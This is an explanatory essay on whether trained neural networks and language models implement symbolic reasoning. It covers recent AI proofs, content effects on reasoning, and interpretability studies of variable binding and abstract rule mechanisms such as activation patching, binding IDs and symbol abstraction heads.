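An open problem in mathematics is a good test of novelty because the training data cannot contain the solution. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a form of Boolean satisfiability called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make them all true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. According to the hypothesis, any method needs time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. Many computer scientists had relied on it for other results.

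The refutation had to provide a faster method and prove that it always works. Such a proof is a long chain of steps, and one false step can make it worthless. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that Lean had checked this proof and that researchers posted simpler versions within days. Anthropic then published its own refutation and said that a Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input.

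The result contrasts oddly with the puzzle results from half a year earlier, when most of the models that Utsho and colleagues tested failed at moderately large satisfiability problems. Inventing a method for every problem of this kind is a far greater achievement than working through one of them, but a system may do the first and still make mistakes in the second, as mathematicians often do.

Quanta Magazine reports another success, in which 10,000 OpenAI agents found in September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Lean also checked that proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists results on subjects as different as sphere packing, group theory and quantum games, so the ability extends to more than one kind of problem.

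In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The tools were familiar, but their use on this problem was apparently new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". That qualification is fair, but compositional generalization only requires combining familiar elements in new ways.

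These proofs show that a system based on a deep network can join many known ideas into a long, correct argument that nobody had made before. The system can also reach a conclusion that contradicts most of the relevant training data, since most of what experts had written about the Exponential Time Hypothesis assumed that it was true.

These proofs are much weaker evidence about whether the system thinks as people do. A proof is the one attempt that worked, and companies have not said how many others failed. Ten thousand agents can explore far more dead ends than one mathematician. A proof also does not show that the system is systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. They would want to know whether a model that can prove one theorem can also prove closely related ones, and a list of successes omits the related theorems it failed to prove.

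### People's mistakes

Critics sometimes compare language models with an ideal reasoner instead of a person. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), Marcus welcomed the Apple paper but conceded that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He replied, as he did about the reversal curse, that computers should do better than people, but this has no bearing on whether the model resembles a human mind.

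People's reasoning also depends on what they already believe. Consider two arguments:

- All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. So penguins can fly.
- All roses need water. Tulips need water. So tulips are not roses.

The first argument is valid because its conclusion follows from its premises, even though one premise is false. The second is invalid, even though its conclusion is true. People tend to reject arguments like the first and accept ones like the second, and Griffiths and colleagues report that knowledge of the world also interferes with language models' judgments of validity. So being swayed by content does not by itself make a model unlike a person.

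Even experts are affected. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that people had probably made little progress on Erdős's conjecture because they believed it was true.

The same mistake can have different causes, however. A person may reject the argument about penguins because they stop checking once a conclusion seems absurd. A language model may reject it because "penguins can fly" is rare in text, or because it has learned from millions of people who make this mistake. Researchers could start to distinguish these explanations by testing people and models on statements that people believe but seldom write down, such as that a spoon is smaller than a house. If a model's errors depended on how often a statement appears in its training data, and people's errors depended on how strongly they believe it, the resemblance would be superficial.

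## Whether trained networks contain symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn expected any systematic network to implement a symbolic system. Researchers can now test this because they can record and alter everything that happens inside a trained network. They have found mechanisms that look a lot like variables and rules, mostly in networks performing short, artificial tasks.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues point out that people often infer from a network's success at a task that it contains a rule describing the task. This inference holds only if the network would fail without the rule, and researchers seldom have evidence that it would.

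### What would count as a symbol

Researchers have called systems "symbolic" for many reasons, for instance because people can read their rules or wrote them by hand. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues consider two criteria more relevant:

- The system has a memory and a separate processor that reads and writes it, like a Turing machine with its tape.
- Its rules do not mention particular inputs. "Return whatever you receive" is abstract in this sense, but "return a for a and b for b" is not, even if the system never receives anything else.

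A system can have such a memory without having abstract rules. Some theorists doubt that a network can even have the memory, because they think its information is so entangled that any change affects everything else. If so, nobody could change the value of one variable in a network without affecting the others.

To implement a symbolic system, a network must also use these representations as that system would. A researcher who can read a variable's value off the network's activity has not shown this, since the value might have no effect on the network's answer.

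### Changing a network's activity

Suppose a language model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. It should answer "Bangkok" when asked for Bob's city. Researchers can find where the model stores the information about Bob's country as follows.

1. They run the model on a second text, which has Italy in place of Thailand, and record the activations at "Italy".
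2. They run it on the original text, but replace the activations at "Thailand" with the recorded ones.
3. They check whether the answer changes to "Rome", and whether the answer about Alice stays the same.

This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The method is most informative when replacing only a few activations has exactly the predicted effect, since replacing all of them would obviously change the answer.

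### Linking people to countries

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this kind of task, mostly in a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights. They proposed that the model marks each linked pair with a tag, which they call a binding ID. The vector for country a in pair k is then

f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the tag. The person in the pair has a matching tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

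For example, suppose the first two numbers of a vector represent the country and the third is the tag. France is (5, 0, 1) and Thailand is (0, 5, 2). Adding 1 to France's tag and subtracting 1 from Thailand's gives (5, 0, 2) and (0, 5, 1). Bob's tag is still 2, which now matches France's, so the model should place Bob in Paris.

Real tags are spread over many numbers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two tags by averaging over 500 texts, then used that difference to swap the tags. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original text.

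| Change to the activations | Questions about first person | Questions about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Change the countries' vectors by random amounts of the same size | 98% | 100% |

The "swap both" result is the most convincing, because two swaps would not have restored the right answers if each had simply damaged the model.

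Tags from other tasks also worked, but less well. With three people and three countries, accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags, 71% with tags from a task about colored shapes and 47% with tags from a task about biographies. Guessing would have scored 33%. The tags worked more reliably in larger models, but the researchers also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism.

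Smolensky designed tensor products to solve the same problem, but nobody designed these tags. Addition is enough here because a transformer keeps a separate vector at each position, so it does not have to combine Alice and Bob into one.

### Longer lists

Later work showed that the tags were only part of the explanation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the models also encode the order in which a text mentions things, and that changing this encoded order changes which things the models link.

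In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights on lists of up to 20 linked groups. They chose pairs of texts for which different ways of looking up an answer would give different results. The table shows a short example about what people love.

| Place in list | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann: ale | Joe: ale |
| 2 | Joe: jam | Ann: pie |
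| 3 | Pete: pie | Pete: jam |
| 4 | Tim: tea | Tim: tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copied the activity at the last word of the second text into the model's run on the original text, just before the model looked up its answer. If this activity means "the second item", the model should answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points directly to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

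The models used a mixture of all three mechanisms. In a list of 20, place in the list largely determined the answer at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of a model's answers in the middle. For one small model, a formula combining all three matched the model's probabilities with a score of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using place alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely.

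Earlier experiments used only two or three pairs, so they missed much of what happens in longer lists. The mixture also differs from an ordinary program, which would look up Ann's favorite the same way wherever Ann appeared.

### Following variables through a program

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how such an ability develops during training. They trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights on 450,000 small programs. Each program had 16 assignments, followed by a line that asked for the value of one variable. This is a shorter example:

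- k = 2
- j = k
- b = j
- w = j
- What is w?

The network has to go from w to j, from j to k, and from k to 2, while ignoring b. The longest chains had four steps.

At first the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right. It then jumped to 56% by using shortcuts, such as giving the number on the first line. This often worked because long chains tended to start near the top. Later it learned to follow the chains, and eventually got over 99.9% of new programs right.

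To see how the network did this, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain and copied activity from the run on the changed program into the original run, one place at a time. The number moved along the chain from line to line through successive layers. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reused an operation instead of learning each step separately.

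Names and numbers were also stored in different parts of the network's activity. Swapping only the number part had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time. This is good evidence against the view that a network's information is too entangled to work as a memory.

The network never stopped using its first-line shortcut. When the answer was on that line, the network usually moved the number straight to the end of the program without following the chain. The researchers could also trace the number only partway through the four-step chains. Because all 26 variable names were common in training, the experiment does not test whether the network could use a new one, which was Marcus's concern.

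### An abstract rule in a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for rules in Llama 3, a pretrained model with 70 billion weights. They used the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had tested on infants. The model received two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made of randomly chosen words. If the first two were "lamp river lamp" and "stone cat stone", it should continue "green fork" with "green". The model completed 95% of the unfinished examples correctly.

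The researchers identified three kinds of attention head that work one after another.

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the last word of each example with the other two. They mark it as an A if it matches the first word and as a B if it matches the second. What they pass on is mainly the place of the match, not the word itself.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
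3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word that plays this role in the unfinished example.

The researchers separated the marks from the words by using examples such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", which is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they copied the activity of the early heads at the final "lamp" from one text to the other, the model moved toward the answer for the other rule. The word was the same in both texts, so the effect must have come from its role.

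They then switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least influential heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all of them before the probability reached zero. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from the ordinary induction heads that copy words, since scores for the two functions were only weakly correlated (0.13).

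The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the output of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why content affects language models' reasoning, and that something similar may happen in people. They traced the mechanism only in problems the model had solved, so the results do not explain its errors.

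### How varied training produces variables

Llama 3's training was too large and mixed to reveal where this mechanism came from. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a similar task with one complete example. They then changed the activity that marked the example's last word as an A or a B. The flip rate is how often this change made the network give the other rule's answer.

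| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 examples | 100% |
| 100 different words, two rules | 5% |
| 100 different words, ten rules | 95% |
| 500 or more different words, two rules | Close to 100% |

Networks trained on 100 words and two rules solved the task without relying on such marks. If training continued long after they became accurate, their flip rate rose sharply too.

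The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seem useful for processing symbols, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or more. Even a plain network without attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as long to learn the task.

This seems to conflict with Marcus's argument about plain networks, but every word in the tests had also occurred in training. In a harder test, networks saw each word only as an A or only as a B during training, and were then tested with the roles reversed. Plain networks trained on 10,000 words passed perfectly, while those trained on 100 words did badly. Each word's vector had 64 numbers, so the 50 words seen in each role could not cover every direction in that space, while 5,000 could. This may explain the difference.

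Calling these small networks "symbolic" may be generous. With two rules, a mark only has to indicate which of two words to repeat, so a switch with two settings could produce the same flip rate. The transformers also developed only the first of the three kinds of head found in Llama 3, and applied the rule differently.

### How much these mechanisms explain

Most of these studies use short texts in a fixed format, and their explanations may not apply far beyond it. Griffiths and colleagues describe a circuit, or group of components that work together, that completes sentences such as "John and Mary went shopping, and John gave a drink to" by finding the name that has appeared only once. The circuit breaks under small changes in sentence structure that a person would hardly notice and that a general rule for finding the recipient should handle. The individual components are more robust, and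 researchers have found some of them in use in other tasks and languages.

Nobody has a complete account of a large model. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to produce one by breaking networks into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team had shifted toward safety work that can pay off within 18 months. A complete account has proven difficult to produce, and the team also needs to investigate misbehavior in current models. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

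These decisions mean that, for now, anyone who says a whole language model implements a symbolic system is generalizing from a few small tasks, though the decisions are not evidence that the models lack symbols.

### Is this an implementation?

Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that these results are what they predicted, since the networks link roles to values, apply rules to the roles and then look up the values again. Yang and colleagues see support for the old claim that humanlike reasoning requires some kind of symbol processing, but also evidence against the claim that such processing has to be innate.

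The networks match a symbolic description less closely than Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example, the VAX computer. A working VAX does exactly what its program specifies. The networks have variables that retain traces of particular words, lookups that depend on an item's position in a list, and shortcuts left over from early training. Even if these count as faults in an implementation, they are part of how the networks normally work.

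Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that a transformer could be the processor of a symbolic system, with the text it reads and writes as the memory, even though it might not be a symbolic system itself. This fits models that write out their reasoning, but it fits less well when a model solves problems without writing the steps. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models.

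### Marr's levels

When Griffiths and colleagues say that symbols describe the problem and not the process, they rely on Marr's three levels of explanation:

- The computational level specifies the problem and its ideal solution.
- The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that a system uses to reach or approximate that solution.
- The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps.

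At Marr's computational level, adding 27 and 15 gives 42. Adding the digits in columns and counting up from 27 are different algorithms for this, and either could run on a brain or a machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn use "implementation" differently from Marr. They mean that a network's activity carries out a symbolic algorithm, which is a claim about how Marr's algorithmic level relates to his implementation level.

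People used to infer symbolic algorithms from behavior, because only symbolic models could combine ideas freely or learn rules from a few examples. Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks can now do these things too, so the behavior is no longer evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level. Symbols are still needed at the computational level, because networks acquired these abilities by learning to approximate symbolic systems such as language and computer code.

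The weak point is the assumption that the networks are not symbolic at the algorithmic level. If Llama 3 completes ABA patterns because it has variables, its success does not show that a system can work without variables. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this, saying that networks might implement symbolic systems or might be so different that symbols have no place in theories of thought, and that the truth is probably in between. Taylor Webb co-wrote both this article and the studies of Llama 3 and of varied training, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

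### A format unlike the human one

In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) argues that transformers process language in a different format from people. A format is the way a representation is structured, regardless of its content. For example, a set has no order, a list puts its items in one order, and a tree can also group them into phrases within phrases. Klein believes cognitive science has shown that people need more structure than a list provides.

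The argument depends on the fact that later words in a language model cannot change the vectors at earlier positions. The word "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" but a noun in "To fish, you are a giant". The words that determine which it is come after "fish", so the model cannot go back and attach "fish" to the right place in a tree. Klein concludes that transformers probably have nothing more structured than a list, and that they model the texts people have written rather than the ability that produced them.

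Klein admits that this argument is not conclusive, because later positions could store information about the whole structure. Klein sees no obvious way for a transformer to do that, but the program-reading network seems to do something similar. Its variables form a branching structure, and the network follows the links from line to line. Computers also store trees in what is basically a long list, by recording where each item's parts are.

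Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the restriction is real but that models can work around it. In "Tim loves tea", information about "tea" cannot move back to "Tim", so when asked who loves tea, the models use a direct pointer to "Tim" instead. Similarly, a listener cannot change what happened in their head when they heard "fish", only how they interpret it afterwards. So the restriction may well make transformers work differently from people, but it does not show that they are limited to lists.

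### Evidence that could separate these views

If a network implements a symbolic system, a description using variables and rules should predict its answers almost as well as running the network does. This should hold for reworded problems and wrong answers too. The formula for long lists is a test of this kind, though it needed three mechanisms where a simple program would need one.

If the network only approximates such a system, its errors should depend on content, such as how common the words are. Researchers could remove the traces of particular words from the variables in Llama 3. If the model's reasoning became more consistent, the traces were probably interference. If its reasoning got worse, the model was relying on the words as well as the variables.

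To test Klein's view, researchers could swap the activity for a whole clause between two sentences and see whether the model treats the clause as a unit. Evidence about people is harder to get, because nobody can do this with human brains. Griffiths and colleagues recommend comparing errors, reaction times and degrees of confidence on tasks that are equally unfamiliar to people and models.

Some disagreement would probably remain, because researchers have not agreed how closely a network must match a symbolic system to count as implementing one.

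### Learned and built-in symbols

A theory with built-in symbols can explain why thought is systematic, but it assumes the symbols without explaining them. An account of how a network learns them could explain more. Li and Webb's experiments show under what conditions variables appear, and the results imply that variables will be missing or slow to develop when the training data lack variety. In Wu and colleagues' network, a general method exists alongside older shortcuts, which might help explain why people are not perfectly systematic.

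This is the kind of explanation that Chalmers said connectionists still needed to give, but so far it applies only to networks trained on artificial patterns. To extend it to people, researchers would have to show that children normally experience enough of the right kind of variety. Large language models cannot settle this, because they learn from text written by people who already think systematically.

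Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept that people learn their symbolic system without giving up their argument, which was about how the mind works and not about whether its symbols are innate. Learning would then explain why people have the system, and the system would explain why their thoughts are systematic. Connectionists would still have explained the origin of a system that the symbolic theory had only assumed.
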